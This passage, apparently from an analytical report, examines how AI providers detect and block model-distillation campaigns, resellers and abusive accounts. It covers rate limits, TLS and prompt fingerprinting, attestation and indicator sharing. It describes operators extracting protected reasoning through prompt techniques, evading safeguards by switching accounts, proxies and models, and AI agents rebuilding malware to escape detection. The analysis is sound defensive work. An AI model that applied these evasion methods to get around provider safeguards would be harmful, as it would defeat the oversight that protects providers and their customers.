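to the cost of each one. With illustrative values of c = $2, r = 200 and T = 10, an account yields 2,000 exchanges and adds $0.001 to each. If the tokens for an exchange cost five cents, that is an increase of only 2%.

Halving the cap to 100 a day doubles the added cost to $0.002. Halving the account's life to five days has the same effect, because r and T appear only as a product. Doing both raises the cost to $0.004. However, a lower cap affects every honest customer who needs more than 100 requests a day, while faster bans affect only operators and the people the provider bans by mistake. A provider should therefore prefer faster bans to a lower cap if it can find bad accounts sooner without making more mistakes.

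The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 allow a rough check on these values. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. At $2 each, the accounts would have added about $0.003 to the cost of each exchange. That is three times the illustrative figure but still small next to the $0.05 for tokens.

Fast bans are considerably more effective when the provider also limits bursts. If an account lasts two hours and the operator can use the whole daily allowance of 200 exchanges at once, the account yields 200 exchanges at one cent each. If the provider uses a token bucket that holds ten credits and refills at 200 a day, the same account yields 10 + 200 × 2/24, or about 27 exchanges, at about 7.5 cents each.

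The model assumes that operators use each account up to the cap. If they stay below it, r is their actual use, and lowering the cap has no effect until it reaches that level. Staying below the cap also raises their cost per exchange. At six exchanges a day for ten days, a $2 account adds more than three cents to each exchange, over 30 times the original figure. Resellers can avoid most of that cost by filling the same accounts with other customers' traffic. The model also leaves out free credit, which can make an account worth more than it cost, and stolen keys, whose price may have little to do with the cost of opening an account.

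### What a limit can't stop

Limits cap the harm from any one account, which is especially useful when someone steals a key. A thief with a key from Anthropic's Start tier can run up at most $500 in charges in a month, unless the tier changes. A Scale tier key allows up to $200,000, so large customers still need to set lower limits themselves.

Limits also force operators to spread large campaigns over more accounts, which costs money and gives investigators more accounts to link. But at 200 requests per account per day, the 20,000-account network could still send 4 million requests a day, more than Alibaba did at its peak.

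Rate limits hinder patient adversaries the least. Tarjan considers a rate limiter appropriate when users can slow down without affecting the outcome of their requests, and he finds that Stripe's customers almost always can. A laboratory that collects training data over several weeks can also slow down, so a limit delays it but doesn't change what it receives. A person who needs only one dangerous answer about biology may never come close to a cap.

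Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. These methods include account bans, classifiers and restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts as well as usage caps, so the figure is weak evidence that caps work on their own.

### Honest heavy users

A single developer with a coding agent can easily send more requests than the accounts in the 2026 campaigns averaged. Agents typically send a new request after each step, so one that takes a step every ten seconds for eight hours sends 2,880 requests, more than three times Alibaba's average per account. Providers also sell bulk processing as an ordinary product. Anthropic's batch service lets a Start customer submit up to 100,000 requests in one batch.

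High volume doesn't reliably distinguish a fraudulent business from an honest one either. The fake dating apps that used Claude sent about 170,000 messages a day and reached at least 25,000 people. That averages under seven messages a day per person, which would be normal for a genuine chat service.

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for paid Claude subscriptions, which are separate from API accounts. Some subscribers had been running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a $200 plan, according to Al-Sibai in *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits*. The existing limit reset every five hours, so a program that ran continuously could use its full allowance in every period, a pattern that a weekly limit could catch.

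Anthropic also meant the new limits to discourage account sharing and resale, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability*. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of users. The $200 plan still included 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, enough at the upper end to run almost three agents continuously. Heavy users complained anyway, including one who had already spent $350 on AI that month. Subscribers on the more expensive plans could buy extra use at API prices, which let honest customers keep working at a higher cost and removed the discount that made resale profitable.

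Anthropic and Google also let customers apply for higher limits, although Google doesn't guarantee an increase. This lets a provider keep its default limits low without permanently holding back established businesses, but a small company whose product suddenly becomes popular may have to wait for an increase while its users get errors.

Tarjan recommends running a new limit silently before enforcing it, to see which traffic it would block, and then adjusting it or helping customers change their software. A model provider could use the same trial to compare how many known fraudulent accounts and how many long-standing customers would reach the limit. If the limit would stop far more coding agents than resellers, the provider can find out before any customer loses a day's work.

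## Writing signatures for clients, networks and prompts

A signature targets a known source of abuse, whereas identity checks and rate limits apply to every customer. Investigators can build one from the software an operator uses to send requests, the network the requests come from, or the prompts. They try to match as much of the operator's traffic as possible and as little of anyone else's.

### Headers and handshakes

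The simplest client signatures use the user agent, the header that names the client software. But the sender can put any name in this header.

The TLS handshake takes more effort to disguise because an encryption library usually builds it, and many programmers never look at it. The client begins with a ClientHello message, which lists the encryption methods it supports (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions). Different libraries send different lists, so a Python script usually looks different from a browser even if it sends Chrome's user agent.

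JA3, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2017, condenses this message into a short code. It takes the client's TLS version, cipher suites, extensions, elliptic curves and curve formats, keeps each list in the order the client sent it, and hashes the result. The same items in a different order give a different hash.

On 20 January 2023, an ordinary update to Google's Chrome browser began shuffling the order of its TLS extensions for every connection. Google wanted to stop servers from relying on a fixed order, which could have made later changes to Chrome difficult. Before the update, up-to-date copies of Chrome had produced the same JA3 fingerprint on most platforms. Foote, Kumar and Woodson's *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* puts the number of possible orders at nearly 15 factorial, or about 10¹². Practically every connection therefore gets its own fingerprint,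 which makes JA3 almost useless for recognising Chrome, the world's most popular browser.

The security company FoxIO released a successor, JA4, in September 2023. JA4 sorts the cipher suites and extensions before hashing them. A client that shuffles three extensions can send them in six orders, which would produce six JA3 fingerprints but only one JA4 fingerprint. Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* gives this example:

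`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_b186095e22b6`

An analyst can read the first part directly. The client used TLS over an ordinary TCP connection (t), supported version 1.3 (13) and named the domain it wanted (d). It offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions (1516), and listed HTTP/2 first among its web protocols (h2). The second part is a hash of the sorted cipher suites. The last part is a hash of the sorted extensions combined with the signature algorithms the client supports (Bocharov and Martinetti, *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, 2024). JA4H, a fingerprint from the same family, describes the client's HTTP behaviour instead (APNIC, *JA4+ network fingerprinting*, 2023).

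Sorting also discards the order of the extensions. According to Stamus Networks' *JA3 fingerprints fade browsers embrace TLS extension randomization*, this makes a fingerprint worse at distinguishing clients that don't shuffle their extensions. Two programs that send the same extensions in different fixed orders have different JA3 fingerprints but may share a JA4 fingerprint. Adam Cassar, writing for the security company Peakhour, warns against treating a JA4 value as a client's identity.

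A fingerprint usually identifies software that many people use. Customers who install the same version of a provider's Python library on similar machines may all produce the same value, so blocking it would cut them all off. Blocking a value just because it is unfamiliar is also risky. Bocharov and Martinetti of Cloudflare saw customers block a new JA3 fingerprint and then discover that it came from a new browser release or a phone update. Cloudflare now shows customers how each JA4 fingerprint has behaved across its network in the past hour, including the share of requests that came from browsers. This helps a website distinguish a popular new browser from a bot, but it helps a model provider less, because most API callers are programs.

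A proxy reseller's server opens its own connection to the provider, so the provider sees a handshake from the reseller's software, not its customers'. If that software is unusual, its fingerprint may link accounts that share no card or address. However, Bocharov and Martinetti say fingerprints are easy to spoof, and an operator who imitates a popular client is hard to distinguish from that client's honest users.

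### Network addresses

Providers can judge an IP address by its history or its owner. Address reputation is a score based on past abuse, and a provider can compile these scores from its own bans or buy them from a security company. A hosting-range rule uses public records to identify addresses that belong to data-centre companies, so it can flag an address that nobody has abused before.

A rule against hosting ranges is useful to an online shop because shoppers normally connect from homes and phones. Many honest requests to a model API come from data centres, where customers run their software. A provider that blocked a large cloud company's addresses would therefore cut off many legitimate businesses. The rule makes more sense for consumer subscriptions, although people who use VPNs or write code on rented machines would still trigger it.

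Operators can avoid data-centre addresses by using residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. Okta notes that these addresses often have little or no history of malicious activity, which makes them risky to block. A ban could also cut off the household, and the address may soon pass to another. On mobile networks, many unrelated subscribers may share one address at once.

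One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic suspended his week-old account before he had used any of its $5 credit, then rejected his appeal without explanation. He suspected the VPN he had used to sign up on a conference's public Wi-Fi. Another user, who had lost three accounts, blamed certain types of payment card. Neither knew the actual cause, so these stories are weak evidence about Anthropic's rules. They do show that ordinary behaviour can lie behind a suspicious IP address, which is a good reason to use an address to prompt a closer look and not as the sole basis for a ban.

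### Matching one prompt in four ways

In February 2026, Anthropic published a 35-word data-analyst prompt that approximates ones it had seen distillers use. The prompt became suspicious only because of how many variations of it there were. To count the variations, a provider first needs a way to recognise them as versions of one template.

Exact matching is the simplest method. The provider hashes the text and looks for the same hash elsewhere. It has to hash the instructions separately from the data that follows them, or every new dataset will produce a new hash. Even then, changing one word prevents a match.

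A fuzzy hash condenses a text into a code, so that similar texts get similar codes. One method breaks each text into overlapping three-word sequences and estimates how many of them two texts share. Anthropic's template contains 33 such sequences. Changing "expert" to "experienced" alters three of them, so the two versions share 30 of 36 distinct sequences, or 83%, and a threshold of 70% would group them.

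Similarity is much lower when the provider compares whole requests. If each request consists of the template followed by 365 words of unique data, two requests with identical instructions share only 33 of 763 distinct sequences, or about 4%. Fuzzy hashing therefore also works best on separate parts of a request.

An embedding represents a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, which a language model computes. The provider compares two lists, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

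cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 usually means they are unrelated. This method can group paraphrases that share almost no words. It can also group the distiller's template with an honest analyst's prompt, since both are requests for much the same thing. Raising the threshold excludes more of honest users' prompts, but also more paraphrases.

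The fourth method is a written rule. Malware analysts use a language called YARA to describe families of malicious files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code and sets a condition for a match, such as "any two of these three". A similar rule for prompts might require the phrase "data analyst" and at least two of "statistical rigor", "data-driven insights" and "transparent reasoning". The rule would still match if the operator reworded one of those three phrases. An analyst can also read the rule, see why it flagged a customer and correct it, which is much harder with an embedding.

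The table shows how the four methods would probably treat five requests, compared with the original template.

| Request | Exact match | Fuzzy hash | Embedding | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions with new data | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| "Expert" changed to "experienced" | No match | Match | Match | Match |
| Complete paraphrase | No match | No match | Probable match | No match |
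| Honest analyst's own prompt for similar work | No match | No match | Possible match | Probably no match |
| Honest customer who copied the template from a public guide | Match | Match | Match | Match |

A provider can't tell the honest customer in the last row from the distiller by the text alone, so it also has to count how many requests and accounts match.

Even a count across accounts can raise false alarms, though behavioural classifiers may do better. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a test that looks for coordinated accounts whose prompts concentrate on a topic that ordinary traffic rarely covers. It caught 79% of distillation campaigns that used a set of generated maths questions, and 94% when the same questions came with a fixed template. In a separate experiment, rephrasing each problem in four ways lowered detection only from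 88% to 80%. But honest groups that ran a standard set of school maths problems from three or ten accounts to evaluate a model set off the test in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. A broader exam covering many subjects set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks. The paper advises providers to expect evaluation work among the alarms and to review each alarm before acting.

### The dispute over third-party coding tools

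Anthropic's subscribers can use Claude Code for a flat monthly price, and other developers built tools that logged in with a user's subscription. One of them, OpenCode, sent headers that made Anthropic's server treat it as Claude Code. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, Anthropic began blocking such imitations in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said these tools caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that the company couldn't properly diagnose. He acknowledged that the new filters had automatically banned some users by mistake and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

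Many developers thought the real reason was cost. One pointed out that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering third-party agents such as OpenClaw, although users could still run them by paying for API access or extra usage. This time Anthropic's stated reasons included capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the tools were hard to support sustainably because they bypassed caching, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). Claude Code arranges its requests so that Anthropic can reuse text it has already processed, which makes them cheaper to answer.

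Anthropic kept changing the rules. In May, it announced a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the subscription. The developer Theo Browne said this would cut usage by a factor of 25 for people who relied on certain outside tools. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. In November, however, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still barred outside developers from offering Claude logins in their products or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. The developers of Moltis, another third-party tool, explain that Anthropic has no way for outside projects to register their own client IDs for this login. A tool that uses the login therefore can't identify itself honestly.

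David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Another critic argued on Hacker News that tying a subscription to one client harms competition, because someone else might write a safer or more efficient coding agent. Other developers thought Anthropic had been gentle with people who were abusing a subscription. The cost argument is a good reason to charge more for these tools, but it doesn't make their use a sign of fraud or distillation. When hobbyists imitate Claude Code to save money, a false client name also becomes weaker evidence that someone is a reseller.

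A later error showed that a text signature can catch even the genuine client. Claude Code includes information about the state of a user's project in the instructions it sends to the model. If the project's history mentioned a file called HERMES.md, Anthropic's system could mistake Claude Code for a third-party agent called Hermes and charge the user extra. Customer support initially told one user that it couldn't compensate him. Shihipar, posting on Hacker News as trq_, later promised everyone affected a full refund and credits equal to their monthly subscription. Several developers objected that Anthropic had silently changed the billing, when refusing the request would have made the mistake obvious. One suggested that Anthropic might have kept quiet to avoid helping people get around the rule.

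A Reddit user discovered that Anthropic had also hidden a check aimed at resellers inside Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), when a user connected through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address pointed to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. It recorded the result through tiny changes to the date format and an apostrophe in the instructions it sent. A reseller's server that forwarded those instructions intact would pass the mark on to Anthropic, even though the customer's own handshake and address never reached the company.

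Shihipar said the check was an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the check, and he promised that the next day's release would remove it. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the rollback on 1 July.

The Reddit user considered the secret transmission a fundamental violation of trust, especially by a program that can read a user's files and run commands. He also argued that skilled attackers could easily bypass the check. They could do so once they knew about it, but until then it might have exposed resellers who were unaware of it. Keeping it secret from them meant hiding it from honest users too. The check could also have marked some of those users, such as an employee who had returned from Shanghai without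 resetting a laptop's clock and connected through a company proxy with a Chinese domain.

### What a client can prove about itself

All of these checks rely on what the client reports about itself, and the person running the client can change the report. Putting a secret code in the official program helps only a little, because anyone with a copy can try to extract the code.

Cryptographic attestation uses a key that the user can't easily copy, typically one the manufacturer locked inside a security chip. The server sends the device a random number. The device computes a hash of the client software, and the chip signs that hash together with the random number. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the official program's hash. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

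If the chip and the measurement are sound, attestation shows that a genuine device has just attested to an unmodified program. It doesn't show who is using the program or why, and a script can operate a genuine client as easily as a person can. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), MiniMax used Claude Code itself for internal software development and collected training data from it. Attestation would not have distinguished those requests from an honest developer's.

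Customers of the reseller Poison Claude also ran Claude Code, which the service told them to configure to connect to the reseller's server. Attestation could help, but only if the signed statement covered the connection as well as the program. Otherwise, the reseller could forward the API provider's challenge to a customer's machine and pass back a valid answer.

Attestation also works poorly for an API, because customers write their own software and there is no official program to compare it with. A provider could require approved devices, but that would exclude people with older or unusual computers. Anthropic requires companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products to leave the program unmodified, but its published rules present this as a contract condition and don't mention attestation.

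Private Access Tokens are a milder form of the same idea. The device's maker vouches for the device, and a website receives a token that doesn't identify the device's owner. Foote and colleagues suggest that such technology may eventually replace passive fingerprinting of browsers. The tokens protect users' privacy better than fingerprinting does, but their anonymity also prevents a provider from using them to link two accounts to one device.

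### Sharing indicators, and what publication gives away

The American agencies' advisory describes distillers who spread their work across several providers and switch automatically to another route when one company blocks them. An indicator that one provider discovers may therefore be most useful to the provider the distillers turn to next. The advisory urges model developers, cloud platforms and gateways to compare their records. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the campaigns it disclosed in February.

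Companies can easily exchange addresses and domain names, but shared fingerprints work only if everyone computes them the same way. According to Bocharov and Martinetti, different tools often produced different JA3 values for the same client, which made them unreliable for sharing. Prompts are harder to share because they may contain customers' confidential information. A company can send a hash instead, but an exact hash matches only identical text. BinaryShield, cited in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), uses privacy-preserving fingerprints to share threat intelligence between language-model services.

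Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists an honest company's address, the company may lose access to several models at once. Each provider might then treat the others' blocks as independent confirmation, even though they all came from the same error. To guard against this, a provider could record each indicator's source and supporting evidence, and withdraw the indicator everywhere if an appeal succeeds.

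Security teams often mark shared information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which ranges from RED, for named recipients only, to CLEAR, for anyone. The agencies marked their advisory CLEAR, so distillers can read it too. They advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price. An operator can learn from this which behaviour attracts attention, but not how much of it a particular provider tolerates. Anthropic similarly published only an approximation of the data-analyst prompt.

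Okta published more specific details, including domain names that Poison Claude used. Any company can add these to a blocklist, but the operator can also see which ones to replace. Okta notified Cloudflare and Anthropic before publishing, which gave them a chance to act while the operator might still be unaware of the investigation. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one Poison Claude site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against another.

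## How long a blocked signature stays useful

A signature starts to lose value when the operator it targets notices the block. If a provider blocks the address of a reseller's server, the reseller can rent another, and the old address will soon match little except past traffic. The block's effect depends on how long the operator worked freely before it and how long the replacement takes.

### A model of blocking and replacement

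Suppose that an operator starts using a new variant, such as a fresh batch of accounts or a reworded prompt, and the provider takes D days to detect and block it. The operator then needs R days to prepare a replacement, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle lasts D + R days and the operator has access for D of them, so the share of time with access is

D / (D + R).

If the provider takes three days to block a variant and the operator needs one day to replace it, the operator has access 75% of the time. If the provider cuts its time to two hours, the share falls to 2/26, or about 8%. But if the operator then learns to replace the variant in one hour, the share climbs back to 2/3, or about 67%.

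The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving both leaves it unchanged. It does double the operator's cost per day of access, because each cycle uses up one replacement. If a replacement costs c, each day of access costs c/D. The table applies this formula to an operator who has a single account and pays $20 for each new one, the price one storefront charged for help with a Claude identity check.

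| Time to block | Time to replace | Share of time with access | Hours of access in 30 days | Replacements in 30 days | Cost per hour of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 day | 75% | 540 | 7.5 | $0.28 |
| 2 hours | 1 day | 8% | 55 | 28 | $10 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 67% | 480 | 240 | $10 |

When the provider blocks within two hours, an operator who needs an hour to recover gets almost nine times as much access as one who needs a day, but both pay $10 per hour of access. Faster detection therefore raises the price of access even when the operator recovers quickly.

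In the model, the operator starts work on a replacement only after the block. An operator who instead keeps k variants and uses them one at a time has access for kD / (D + R) of the time, up to 100%. If blocking a variant takes two hours and replacing it takes a day, 13 variants are enough for uninterrupted access. That holds only if the provider has to discover each variant separately. If all 13 use the same payment card or an unusual client fingerprint, the provider can block them together, and the operator again has to wait a day for a replacement.

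### How operators adapted in 2026

Anthropic reported that the February campaigns ran through networks that replaced each banned account with another. An article in Just Security says this happened "within hours", but Anthropic's post gives no time. If that figure is right, and Anthropic banned the accounts within two hours, as it sometimes has, these networks would have been near the last row of the table. The two figures come from different campaigns, so this is only a rough guess.

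When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It did so to get better data rather than to escape a block, but the switch shows that an operator with millions of exchanges under way could reconfigure its collection software in a day.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts, the first of which contained nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took either, but moving traffic to existing accounts takes much less work than opening thousands of new ones.

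The totals suggest that the bans didn't stop Alibaba's campaign for long. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In its September report, Anthropic counted more than 151 million between May and July. The counts cover different periods, and Anthropic may have attributed some older traffic to Alibaba only later, so the increase doesn't measure growth after the letter. But most of the traffic Anthropic eventually found was missing from its first public count.

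Some operators automated the switch between routes, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it switch quickly between methods of access, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. With automatic switching, R is close to zero for as long as any route remains open, and a block by one company mainly sends the traffic to another. The advisory also describes systems that check answer quality for signs of countermeasures, so some operators may notice even a defence that doesn't block anything.

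Stolen credentials can have the same effect. Anthropic describes reseller networks that use a stolen key until it is exhausted, then switch to the next. It also found a Russian-speaking criminal group that automatically registered accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, got them through identity verification and stored them for later. Those accounts weren't for AI models, but they show how an operator can do the slow work of replacing accounts before any are blocked.

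Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that field than Anthropic's older models. Switching accounts could not get Zhipu past these safeguards, because its questions still had to be about cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the safeguards degraded the attempts until Zhipu gave up on Fable.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they considered those safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve security challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. The defence of Fable worked, but some of the misuse moved to another provider, and measurements of Fable alone would not have shown this.

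### The contest over hidden reasoning

Operators adapted their prompts as well as their accounts, especially when seeking reasoning traces. Some first tried to get around Anthropic's protections with plain instructions, and others later disguised their requests. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If each request cost five cents, the test cost about $600. Signatures for the techniques that failed would not have stopped the ones that succeeded.

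OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against its models in July. Operators manipulated interactions with the models to make them reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when it involved more than 4,000 users. Investigators then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July, according to The Tribune.

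Those dates allow two estimates of D. OpenAI took 27 days from the first activity, or about four from the start of the spike. An operator who could recover in a day would have had access 96% of the time on the longer estimate and 80% on the shorter. OpenAI calls the July start its "earliest observed activity", which leaves open whether staff noticed it at the time or found it later in the logs. These percentages also don't measure how often the attempts succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI published no success rate.

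OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, and it also closed a pathway that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover the contents. This kind of repair raises R because a new account or a reworded prompt won't get around it, so the operator has to discover a new technique. The increase isn't permanent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that security researchers found a related weakness that OpenAI's August repairs hadn't covered, and that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October. OpenAI has since strengthened the protection again. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of one type of simulated attack fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

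Attempts continued after the July campaign ended. In November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week to combat distillation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. A steady weekly figure suggests that operators are still opening or stealing accounts about as fast as OpenAI finds them.

The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of how much access adversaries have. If OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a week and each lasts two hours, only about 119 are active at any moment (10,000 × 2/168). If each lasts a week, 10,000 are active. If a provider publishes its ban counts but not how long the accounts lasted, outsiders can't tell these two situations apart.

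### Who was behind the campaigns

Anthropic and OpenAI can observe requests, accounts, payments and network addresses, but they usually have to infer which company directed the requests and whether it trained a model on the answers. For example, Anthropic saw traffic move from one pool of accounts to another and concluded that Alibaba controlled both, but it has not published most of the evidence for that conclusion. Sometimes a provider can see part of the training in the requests themselves, as when SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

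OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company cited no technical evidence. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, since publishing the evidence would show Moonshot what to change, but without it outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many of the 15,000 users it had connected to Moonshot.

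The most public dispute concerned Moonshot's model Kimi K3. On 22 July, Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts also doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities.

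The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out some use of them. Anthropic first launched Fable in June and then withdrew it for a time, so Moonshot had somewhat longer than Xian's 15 days. Developers also often add this kind of data in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, as Anthropic had accused it of doing in February.

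The official accounts don't fully match. In September, the three US agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month says that only one of its distillation cases, Zhipu's, involved Fable. The agencies may have had other information, or Anthropic may have left some cases out.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. At least one of those details must be wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the rest of the list, but it doesn't undermine the separate evidence from Anthropic's own records.

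Other evidence points towards some copying. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's outputs could cause this, but so could conversations with Claude that people had posted online. Anthropic also later reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, so an answer that claimed to come from Claude might actually have come from it. This was harder to check because Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when The Insider reported the analysis.

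China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory on 9 September, saying that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Several researchers whom Shen quotes made the related objection that a model's output isn't under copyright. These arguments concern whether distillation is wrong, not whether the companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which would break a provider's terms in any case.

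A provider can block an account network without establishing who operates it, because D and R don't depend on the operator's identity. Attribution matters more when a government is considering sanctions, or when a provider wants to close several pools of accounts together. A mistaken attribution is more serious in those cases because it can affect a whole company and its customers.

### When AI makes the replacements

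The clearest evidence that AI can shorten R comes from a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006. Its work resembles that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to run much of the operation, including maintaining the malware.

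The agents did the rebuilding on their own. Once a new version went undetected, the group moved it to disposable servers for use in live attacks. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Some of the group's malware also affected D, the other term in the ratio, by stopping victims' computers from receiving security updates. A new signature might never reach those computers, so D could be very long however fast the security company worked.

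Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The case shows that a state-backed group automated the rebuilding of detected programs. Anthropic's report doesn't give the time an agent took to rebuild one or the time a person would have needed, so the drop in R can't be calculated from it.

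The comparison with model APIs holds best for prompts and client software. An agent can reword a prompt or change how a program formats its requests as easily as it can modify malware, and probably more easily. The comparison is weaker for accounts, because AI can fill in a sign-up form but can't create a valid passport or make a bank issue a card. The operator still has to buy, borrow or steal these.

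Testing is also harder against an API. A malware author can install a security product on a private computer and test new versions of the malware against it without the product's maker knowing. Someone testing prompts against Claude generally has to send them to Anthropic, which can record every attempt. The laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques therefore gave Anthropic a large sample of its methods, including many that failed. A provider can also update defences on its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install them. Both differences help the provider keep D short, even if AI also shortens R.

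### The case for signatures

Signatures take little computation to check. A computer can compare an address or a hash with a list almost instantly, while a behavioural classifier has to process the text of each request. A provider can therefore check all its traffic against thousands of signatures and save the slower analysis for whatever remains.

Signatures are also precise against operators who don't change their methods, including some very large ones. Anthropic says that in the largest distillation campaign it has measured, Alibaba's software inserted a fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Few honest customers would send the same text, so a match with a simple text signature would have been strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the campaign this way.

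When some operators adapt to a block, the signature's remaining value depends on how much of the abusive traffic they sent. Suppose 100 operators use the same tool, a provider blocks its fingerprint, and ten of them replace the tool within a day. The signature still stops the other 90 operators, but if the ten sent 90% of the abusive traffic, it now stops only a tenth of the misuse it caught on the first day. The 2026 campaigns suggest the operators who send the most traffic are often among those best able to adapt.

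A signature can remain useful after it stops blocking anything, because the provider can search old traffic for it. OpenAI's investigation grew from 4,000 users to 15,000 when staff looked for related prompts. Such searches work only while the provider still has the records. The July campaign lasted 27 days from its first known request, and OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. If OpenAI had started looking a week or two later, some of the earliest requests might already have been gone.

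Old signatures can also connect operations that happened months apart or on different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a report by Anthropic let OpenAI link an influence operation on Claude to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI's report also says that some persistent actors appeared to have changed their behaviour to remove telltale signs. An operator who removes one sign may leave another, and investigators who recorded both can still make the connection.

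For the same reason, publishing an old indicator can be worthwhile. In September, Anthropic published a network address that the fake dating apps had used in April. Blocking the address at that point probably stopped nobody, since the operators had five months to move. But another company could still search its April records for the address and discover that the same people had been its customers.

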